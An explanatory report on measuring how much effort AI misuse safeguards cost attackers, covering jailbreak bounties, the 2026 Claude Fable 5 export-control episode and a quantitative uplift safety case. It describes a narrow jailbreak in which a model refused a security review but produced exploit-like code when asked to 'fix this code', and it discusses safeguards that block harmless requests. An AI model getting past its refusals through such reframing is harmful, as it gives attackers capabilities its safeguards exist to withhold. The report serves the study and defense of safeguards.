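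Pay affects how hard testers try. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes a $25,000 bounty for the first universal jailbreak that gets GPT-5.5 to answer five biological questions, with testing from late April to late July. Suppose a skilled tester could earn $150 an hour elsewhere and has a one in ten chance of winning. The expected prize is $2,500, which is worth about 17 hours of work. If nobody claimed such a prize, the safeguard could still cost less than $25,000 to break, because few people would have a good reason to spend close to that much trying. By comparison, the extortionist who used Claude Code in 2025 demanded up to $500,000 from a single victim.

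Legal risk can also keep capable testers away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to get harmful answers breaks developers' usage rules, and that legal protections for security researchers may not clearly cover jailbreaks. Some testers also refuse to sign the confidentiality agreements that bounty programs usually require. Attackers face more serious penalties, but people willing to commit a major crime are unlikely to worry about breaking a company's terms of use.

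The same agreements make testers' failures hard to interpret. Developers generally decide whether a submission counts as a universal jailbreak, often by criteria they don't publish, and a success embarrasses them. When a company reports that testers found nothing, outsiders may not know whether that is literally true or whether the testers found something that didn't meet the company's definition. It would help if companies published how many submissions they rejected and why.

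A tester can stop once the model gives a convincing answer, but an attacker has to use that answer. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, not whether they were correct. A novice who can't spot an error in a laboratory protocol might waste months on it, so jailbreaking the model may take only a small part of the effort needed for a biological attack. Getting from a convincing answer to a working attack is easier in cybersecurity, because the attacker or the model can run an exploit to see whether it works.

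Developers also can't count on jailbreaks to make answers worse. With blocking turned off, the best jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the hacking benchmark only from 83.6 to 83.0 percent.

Most of these tests look for universal jailbreaks, so they reveal little about how much effort a narrow one takes. In June 2026, an alleged narrow jailbreak led to the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5. A month later, the same model withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's combinations.

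## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 over a narrow jailbreak

In June 2026, a narrow jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls on Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic cut off every user for more than two weeks. Anthropic said the jailbreak revealed only software flaws that weaker public models could also find. The government was in effect holding Fable to a worst-case standard that no developer is known to have met. The episode gives some idea of the disruption that overestimating attackers can cause.

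### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable was for the public and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever used. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a program that gives selected organizations Anthropic's best hacking models for defensive work.

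Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised it with White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

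The next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national could use them, inside or outside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models off for everyone.

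On June 26, the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1. By then, Fable had been unavailable for roughly five times as long as it had been available. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

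### What the jailbreak produced

The most detailed account of Amazon's paper is Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist whom Anthropic asked to read the paper. It explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security issues, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the fixes.

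Anthropic adds that in one case Fable wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Such code can differ little from a test script, because one way to check a fix is to try the attack it should stop.

Anthropic then tested other models on the same problems. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and every model tested could produce the same exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

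Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result and chose Moussouris as a reader. There seems to have been little other independent review. In *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* (Sy and Hudgins), a Wall Street Journal reporter says that many experts who had seen the report considered the government's response an overreaction, but Moussouris believed that no other outside expert had read it. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter against the controls. The letter is good evidence that defenders wanted the model back, but it is weak evidence about the jailbreak because, as Moussouris acknowledges, colleagues who signed hadn't read the paper.

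### The case for each side

Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) on the night of the order. The company said that government, private and internal testers had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It also suspected that no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, companies could release almost no new models.

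Other jailbreaks of Fable already existed. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that Fable's model card described one by the UK's AISI. AISI's testers built it within hours for single questions and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. Their success is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reassuring tone, unless the jailbreak was too narrow to count as universal. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the AI security company 0DIN worked on Fable, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The suspension cut 0DIN's testing short, so the count for Fable is a minimum.

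The government's account comes mainly from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarizes that account, in which officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks argued that it is hard to call a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon anything but serious. A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had given the company no details of the threat.

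Officials also answered the point about weaker models. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. By that reasoning, a jailbreak of Fable is more serious than one of GPT-5.5 because it might give the attacker access to Mythos. This is a reasonable worry about an unusually capable model, and Anthropic had encouraged it by warning for months how dangerous such models were.

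But the argument works only if this jailbreak gives access to those abilities. Amazon's demonstration couldn't settle that, because finding simple, known flaws doesn't show whether Fable would reveal difficult ones. A better test would start with 100 flaws that Mythos can find and weaker models can't. Testers would ask Fable to fix the code and count how many of the flaws it repaired, since comparing the old code with the new would show an attacker where each flaw was. If Fable had repaired 40, the government would have had good reason for alarm. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparisons it describes all use the flaws in Amazon's report.

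The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a suspicion that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out. Trust had already suffered after Anthropic added about 50 organizations to a list of Mythos users that the government had approved. If these reports are right, the order is weaker evidence of how governments will treat narrow jailbreaks in general.

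The process also involved unusually little review. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

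The 99 percent figure applies only to the specific technique in the report, and other wordings may get past the classifier more often. Moussouris argues that removing the underlying ability would make the model worse at repairing code, because the prompts worked by asking for code repairs. The new classifier therefore guards against behavior that Anthropic itself considered routine defensive work and nearly harmless, and it flags more innocent requests during ordinary coding.

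Two other changes burden users much less. Anthropic set up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and it opened a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable. Both should shorten the time a jailbreak keeps working after people begin to share it. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks.

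### How the severity framework works

Anthropic and its Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also began drafting a common way to grade jailbreaks. Anthropic published an early version, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), in July. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means three, a critical jailbreak is 27 times as serious as a low one.

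An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a level. The table applies these axes to Amazon's jailbreak, using what Anthropic and Moussouris have disclosed.

| Axis | High score | Low score | Amazon's jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Zero, if Anthropic's comparisons are right |
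| Breadth | Works on many targets and kinds of attack | Works on a single vulnerability | Low to medium: several flaws, but mostly one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponization | Works in one or two tries with little skill at prompting | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Medium: simple wording, then several manual steps |
| Discoverability | Already public, or easy to find | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Disputable: secret at first, but easy to guess |

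A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, the lowest rating, without being scored on the other axes. Amazon's jailbreak therefore gets this rating on the evidence Anthropic has published.

That result is fragile, because if an assessor gave the jailbreak even one point for capability gain, the other three scores would count too, and some of them are not low. Discoverability is the hardest to score. Under the draft, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets no points, while one so obvious that it might as well be public gets full points. On June 12, "fix this code" arguably fit both descriptions. Two honest assessors who disagreed slightly about capability gain could therefore end up more than one level apart, and capability gain was what Anthropic and the government were arguing about.

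Assessors can raise the calculated level, for instance if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no quick repair is possible, but they can't lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A public prompt that turns off safety behavior across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a harmless example of a database attack copied from common tutorials is CJS-0.

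Ratings also change as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model finding Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If the model had found it that month, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same output would be rated zero.

This baseline makes sense for a single incident, because attackers gain nothing from a model that tells them only what a free scanner would. Over several years it could lower standards, because each company's weakly guarded models become part of the baseline for everyone else. The same jailbreak would then get a milder rating as the industry became more dangerous. The companies whose models are being rated also wrote the draft, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* recommends that an independent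 standards group take it over.

Resilient Cyber's other criticism draws on experience with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated software flaws for nearly two decades. CVSS base scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw, and organizations that relied on them alone often fixed the wrong things first. None of the four CJS axes measures whether anyone is using a jailbreak either, though Anthropic mentions active attacks on power grids or banks as an example of what would trigger its fastest response. CNAS proposes a rival set of axes that includes "depth", or whether a jailbreak keeps working through long agentic tasks. That would be a useful addition, since a jailbreak that fails after one answer is much less useful for running an attack through an agent.

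### The cost of blocking too much

Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. Users were already complaining before the suspension, and the new classifier made the problem worse.

Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* mentions a question about bee flatulence that triggered the biological weapons filter. Resilient Cyber's article describes its author being switched to Opus 4.8 after asking Fable for recent research on jailbreaks. Other users reported restrictions on basic biology questions and coding, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. These are anecdotes, and people whose requests go through rarely write about it.

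At launch, Anthropic said that Fable's safeguards activated in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. This is the closest available figure to a rate of mistaken blocks, but it also counts correct blocks and predates the new classifier. Anthropic says that mistakes have become more common but gives no number.

An average over all users can also hide a heavy burden on a few. Suppose the safeguards step in during 4 percent of sessions, that 5 percent of sessions involve security or biology, and that these account for four-fifths of the interruptions. The share of security and biology sessions with an interruption is then

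(0.04 × 0.8) ÷ 0.05 = 64 percent

Most customers would hardly notice the safeguards, but a security engineer would run into them in most sessions. Opus 4.8 still answers, so the safeguards do less damage than an outright refusal would. But defenders who need Fable because Opus isn't good enough lose the most, and few of them will qualify for Mythos.

Monitoring also has drawbacks. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, a policy it says has "real costs" with customers, according to The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

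The suspension was a far less selective safeguard than any classifier. It took Fable from people writing ordinary software and Mythos from organizations using it to find and repair their own flaws, even though the reported problem was with Fable's safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss also set back the cyber capabilities of US allies. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so each user lost only the advantage of Fable or Mythos over the next best model. That loss might be small for an office worker but large for a team trying to fix a difficult flaw before attackers found it. Attackers could still use other companies' models.

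### When one jailbreak should change the target

A developer that learns of a new jailbreak has to decide whether to repair that one weakness or to assume a stronger attacker from then on. Uplift should come first in this decision. The harm that a jailbreak adds is roughly

number of attackers who use it × (harm each can do with it − harm each can do with the best alternative)

If the part in brackets is zero, the jailbreak adds no harm no matter how many people copy it. This supports the rule that ends the scoring when capability gain is zero, provided someone has tested the jailbreak on tasks hard enough to reveal a gain.

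A universal jailbreak suggests that the whole design rests on a wrong assumption, and the developer should probably raise its target. A narrow one suggests a local weakness, which usually calls for a repair. The exception is a narrow jailbreak with very high uplift, such as one that reliably gets the model to find flaws in the control systems of power stations, because an attacker may need nothing else.

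How easily a jailbreak can be copied mostly determines how fast the developer has to act, but it can also show that the developer was wrong about how much skill attackers need. Anthropic expected successful jailbreaks of Fable to take a lot of effort, yet Amazon's researchers got past a refusal by asking for a repair instead of a review. Anthropic should therefore assume that attackers need no jailbreaking skill for requests near the edge of what Fable allows. Jailbreaks for the most dangerous requests may still take a lot of effort. Fable withstood FAR.AI's tests in July, although it had the new classifier by then.

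Evidence that attackers are using a jailbreak should carry a lot of weight, because it shows that they have found it and think it worth using. A lack of such evidence should count for little at first. Anthropic has reported no malicious cyber activity on Fable, but the model had been public for less than four days when the government acted, which was too little time for attackers to try much or for investigators to catch them.

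CNAS recommends that the government reproduce a reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and match its response to the risk, with removal from public access as the strongest option. In June, that would have meant running Amazon's prompts on weaker models and then trying them on flaws that only Mythos could find. The model's capabilities could have justified a short pause for these tests, but the evidence made public since then doesn't justify a suspension of more than two weeks.

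## A safety case that turns testers' effort into a risk estimate

Seven hours of testers' work might be enough to deter almost every attacker, or almost none. To tell which, a developer also needs to know how many attackers there are, how patient they are and how much the model would help them. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at AISI, combined these with testers' effort in one calculation.

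A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry has written them since 1965. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds for AI misuse. In one, the developer argues that the model can't give attackers much help. In the other, the developer accepts that the model could help them and argues that safeguards reduce the risk enough. Clymer and colleagues wrote an example of the second kind for a hypothetical developer.

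### From testers' hours to a cost curve

The developer's main claim is that its AI assistant doesn't raise expected harm above a limit the developer has set. To support this, it argues that the only serious danger comes from novices following one route to harm, that its safeguards and procedures keep this danger below the limit, and that it will maintain those measures. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Covering the trained scientists in Anthropic's biological cases would require a separate safety case.

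To test the safeguards, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm, and each tester tries to get them answered in any order. The developer scores each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with what the model would give without safeguards. The developer then plots the answers each tester has obtained against the time spent getting past the safeguards, which gives an *evasion cost curve*.

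The curve contains more information than a success rate. As *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) points out, two models can both fail every test within a fixed budget even though one takes ten times as much effort to break. The curve's shape also matters, even when total effort is similar. Suppose one tester spends 40 hours finding a universal jailbreak and then gets 30 answers in two hours, while another needs a new trick for each of the 30 requests and spends 90 minutes on each. The totals are 42 and 45 hours, but the first tester could save everyone else 40 hours by posting the jailbreak.

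The developer tests account bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. Testers in the main trial keep their accounts, but the developer adds time to their score whenever it would have banned them. A second team works out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that testers can't use.

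Finally, the developer combines the curves and extrapolates them beyond its measurements to get E(r), the time an attacker needs to evade safeguards for r requests. E(r) is a probability distribution because some people are faster than others.

### From the cost curve to expected harm

The next step is an *uplift model*, which estimates how much expected harm the assistant adds. It has these inputs:

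- a is the number of attempts per year. An attempt is a project on which a novice spends more than two weeks.
- T is the time an attacker will spend on an attempt, with f(t) as its probability density.
- D is the expected harm from a successful attempt.
- p(t) is the chance of success after time t. It has three versions: p_none without the assistant, p_pre with an unguarded assistant and p_post with a guarded one.
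- Q is the number of harmful requests an attacker makes per unit of time with an unguarded assistant.
- E(r) comes from the testers.

The yearly risk is the number of attempts, times the harm from a success, times the average chance of success:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The uplift is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk without any assistant:

U = R_post − R_none

(The paper's formula for R_none contains p_pre, evidently a misprint for p_none.)

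Safeguards come in through one more equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker using an assistant without safeguards has made r requests by time r/Q. With safeguards, the attacker takes E(r) longer to reach the same point and the same chance of success.

The numbers in this example are invented. Novices make 20 attempts a year, and a success kills 10,000 people. An attacker makes 20 requests per month of work, and getting each one past the safeguards takes three days. Every month of useful work therefore requires two more months of evasion, so attackers progress at a third of the speed they would if the assistant had no safeguards. With no assistant, they progress at a fifth of the speed without safeguards.

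The chance of success after t months with an unguarded assistant is t²/10,000. It rises faster than time because an attacker has to complete several stages to succeed. Six attackers in ten give up after two months, three after six months and one after a year.

| Attacker gives up after | Share of attackers | Chance of success with no assistant | With a guarded assistant | With an unguarded assistant |
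|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 60% | 0.0016% | 0.0044% | 0.04% |
| 6 months | 30% | 0.0144% | 0.04% | 0.36% |
| 12 months | 10% | 0.0576% | 0.16% | 1.44% |
| Average | | 0.011% | 0.031% | 0.276% |

Multiplying the averages by 20 attempts and 10,000 deaths gives about 22 expected deaths a year with no assistant, 61 with a guarded one and 552 with an unguarded one. The guarded assistant's uplift is therefore 39 deaths a year, compared with 530 for the unguarded one. The most patient tenth of attackers account for just over half of the 39.

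### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time shows how sensitive the result is.

| Change | Uplift, in expected deaths per year |
|---|---|
| None | 39 |
| Twice as many attackers | 79 |
| Evasion takes half as long | 116 |
| Every attacker is twice as patient | 157 |
| A shared jailbreak saves 90% of the evasion time | 361 |
| A shared jailbreak saves all of it | 530 |

The shared jailbreak affects the estimated uplift most, followed by attackers' patience. Doubling the number of attackers doubles the uplift, while doubling their patience quadruples it. The quadrupling depends on the invented success curve. If the chance of success rose in a straight line, doubling patience would only double the uplift, and losing the safeguards would multiply it by six instead of more than 13.

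An input's uncertainty also matters. A developer can measure evasion time to some extent, but its guess at the number of attackers could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, which would change the estimated uplift more than anything in the table.

The calculation can also mislead when evasion is slow. If evasion took nine days per request instead of three, the formula would give 11 fewer deaths a year than if the assistant didn't exist, because Clymer and colleagues assume that attackers keep making the same requests however long evasion takes. Real attackers would stop using the assistant, so a developer should never let its estimate fall below the risk without the assistant.

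A developer should also run the calculation for each tester's curve and average the results, instead of averaging the curves first. Suppose half of attackers need one day per request and half need five. The average is still three days, but the uplift rises from 39 deaths to 92, because the faster attackers raise it far more than the slower ones lower it.

### Replacing guesses with field data

Experts supply most of the inputs. Real-world data or trials could replace some of their guesses, but each source has its own bias.

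| Input | Data that could replace a guess | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts (a) | Police records of plots, and accounts reported for serious attempts | Misses hidden attackers and may include people who were only talking |
| Patience (T) | How long banned users had kept working on one project | Too low, because the ban cut the project short |
| Harm per success (D) | Past attacks and natural outbreaks | Past attacks were few and mostly small, and nobody planned the outbreaks |
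| Success without the assistant (p_none) | Past plots, and trials with people who have only the internet | Failed plots often stay secret, which makes success look too likely |
| Success with an unguarded assistant (p_pre) | Trials in which novices use one | Volunteers lack an attacker's motives and time, and work on harmless substitutes |
| Request rate (Q) | Logs of novices doing similar but legitimate laboratory work | Honest users may ask more freely |
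| Evasion time (E) | Time from an account's first blocked request to its first harmful answer | Too high if the quickest successes go unnoticed |

Bias in the data on attackers' patience is particularly dangerous because the risk estimate is so sensitive to patience. If a developer bans most attackers within a month, it will record hardly anyone persisting for longer, even if many would have kept going for a year. Standard statistical methods exist for data cut off like this, but they work poorly if the developer catches the most persistent attackers first.

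Trials can give better estimates of how likely people are to succeed with an assistant's help, and Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should run them as standard practice. In one trial, Anthropic gave participants two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 percent on average, compared with 25 percent for those who had only the internet. But every participant's plan contained critical failures, so a score 2.5 times as high doesn't mean a real attack would be 2.5 times as likely to succeed.

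*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that models could help people with little biological training perform at or above expert level. They did these tasks on a computer, so a developer would still have to guess how well the same people would do in a laboratory.

The figure for attackers' success without an AI assistant may become the hardest to observe. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn that data on unaided attacks will grow scarce as attackers use AI in ways that nobody records.

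### When everyone gets the same jailbreak

A published jailbreak lowers E(r) for every attacker who copies it, including those who could not have found one themselves. The hours testers needed to discover a jailbreak then no longer matter, because attackers only need time to copy the published one and replace any banned accounts.

Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing after release. Testers may search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, as an attacker would, and the developer buys any that a novice could afford. The developer retrains its safeguards against known jailbreaks every 24 hours. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to fix the safeguards or restrict access.

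To check whether a month is soon enough, the team simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. In the worked example above, someone six months into a project has made two months' progress and has a 0.04 percent chance of success. One more month with the jailbreak would raise that to 0.09 percent, compared with 0.054 percent without it.

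The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts or when they start. That seems optimistic, since news of a working jailbreak could attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried.

Anthropic predicted in 2025 that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. In the worked example, the uplift rises from 39 deaths to 66 if an attacker works at full speed on one day in ten and at a third of full speed on the rest, and to 98 if the full-speed days are one in five. An attacker who saves up questions for the days when a jailbreak works could bring the uplift close to 530.

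By February 2026, Anthropic knew of no such public jailbreak since May 2025, though fixing those testers found privately had taken longer than it hoped. It was also reassured by limited tests in which most jailbreaks made the model's answers worse. But that protection is weakening, as *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy by an average of 20.4 percentage points on Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.1 on the stronger Opus 4.6.

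### How far to trust the estimate

The most serious problem is that experts have to guess how attackers behave when those attackers are rare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of incidents, while biosecurity experts have to reason about sophisticated attacks that have never happened. Experts can use the absence of past attacks to put an upper limit on the number of attackers, but not to produce the best estimate that the model needs.

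Small errors in the guesses also multiply. If a cautious developer doubles the worked example's figures for the number of attackers, the harm per success and each attacker's patience, the estimated uplift rises 16-fold to 628 deaths. That is more than the 530 deaths it would estimate with the original guesses and no safeguards at all.

Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, and that developers can choose cautious values. They also accept that too much caution would amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies needlessly. These replies are fair, but a developer still wouldn't know what to do when some reasonable guesses put the risk above its limit and others put it below.

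The method also depends on testers being at least as good as attackers. Clymer and colleagues would hire skilled people, pay them well for successes and require that they own no shares in the company. They claim only that individual testers are better on average than individual novices. An unusually talented outsider could still publish a jailbreak, so the method relies heavily on continued testing.

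The evidence that the developer will keep its safeguards in place is thin. It consists of the developer's own procedures and a judgment that no outsider is likely to be both able and willing to remove the safeguards. But gaps can also come from inside the company, as one did at Anthropic, where The Next Web reported that biological classifiers didn't run on contractors' conversations for 11 months. A stronger safety case would include regular checks that every safeguard is running on every channel.

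Another weak assumption is that the assistant affects risk only by saving attackers time. It might also persuade more people to try. If the guarded assistant in the worked example doubled the number of attempts, the uplift would be 101 deaths instead of 39.

The choice of baseline can also hide risk. Clymer and colleagues' baseline is a world where the developer hasn't released the assistant but other companies' models are still available. Timm and colleagues found that the cost of breaking frontier models varied more than a hundredfold, so attackers can choose the cheapest one to break. If a competitor's model already lets attackers work at a third of full speed, the uplift in the worked example is zero. Anthropic avoids this problem by also judging what the risk would be if every developer had similar models and practices.

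Even a good estimate would cover only some kinds of misuse. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method works poorly when an attacker needs few requests, can cause harm quickly or can choose among many routes. All three conditions apply to many cyberattacks, and having a month to respond doesn't help when a theft takes three hours.

### Rival models

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) also estimates the risk from individuals or very small groups, but starts with the population instead of the safeguards. The model's six inputs are the number of people at each level of training, the share who could make a virus, the share whom defenders would stop, the share who would try, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow.

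Righetti considers a future AI that lets another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and that also helps plan attacks. Without further safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by such an attacker rises from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a 90 percent range of 1,200 to 305,000 for the higher figure. Unlike Clymer and colleagues, Righetti assumes that people are more likely to try when AI makes success easier.

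Six experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed Righetti's analysis and gave similar estimates, with a median of 8,000 deaths a year in the AI scenario. Because they had seen his analysis, their agreement supports it less than independent estimates would have.

Another approach is to ask experts for the final probability. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median estimate from 46 experts put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI gained certain abilities. One of these was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most forecasters in the study didn't expect AI to beat humans on the test until after 2030, but it had already done so, according to an article on Wish Pittsburgh. Forecasters who so badly underestimated what AI could already do may also misjudge what attackers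 would do with it.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk from cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage. The researchers modeled nine kinds of attack and asked experts how each factor would change as AI did better on hacking benchmarks. AI increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine, and no single factor was consistently the main reason.

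Nine human experts estimated the effects for one kind of attack, ransomware against smaller businesses. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert, who had apparently ignored the baseline, gave a figure a third as large. For the other attacks, the estimates came from AI models simulating experts. In the ransomware case, the human estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times the AI estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

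All these models are easier to calculate if their inputs vary independently, but Jackson and colleagues found that this assumption is rarely justified. For example, a patient attacker is probably also more skilled. If the year-long attackers in the worked example were also the fastest at evading safeguards, the uplift would be higher than 39 deaths.

### Use by developers

Neither AISI nor any developer appears to have published a risk estimate made with the full method. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method as one possible path, which AISI expects others to adapt. Jackson and colleagues report that there is still no agreement on the best way to model AI risk, even though the EU's code of practice tells developers to use state-of-the-art methods.

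Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is the closest published equivalent. It considers several ways an attacker could get lasting help with a known chemical or biological weapon, such as finding a jailbreak, buying one or stealing a trusted customer's key, and explains why each is unlikely. It concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible", without calculating a figure. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to identify a precise target for the strength of its safeguards. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about a different risk, an Anthropic researcher says the company avoids the term "safety case" because it implies a level of rigor that AI safety hasn't reached.

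A developer that doesn't trust the model's absolute numbers can still use it to compare safeguards. In the worked example, safeguards remove 93 percent of the uplift. That figure stays the same regardless of how many attackers there are or how many people a successful attack kills, because both numbers cancel out. The percentage depends mainly on how much the assistant speeds up an attacker's work and how much the safeguards slow it down, which developers can at least partly measure.
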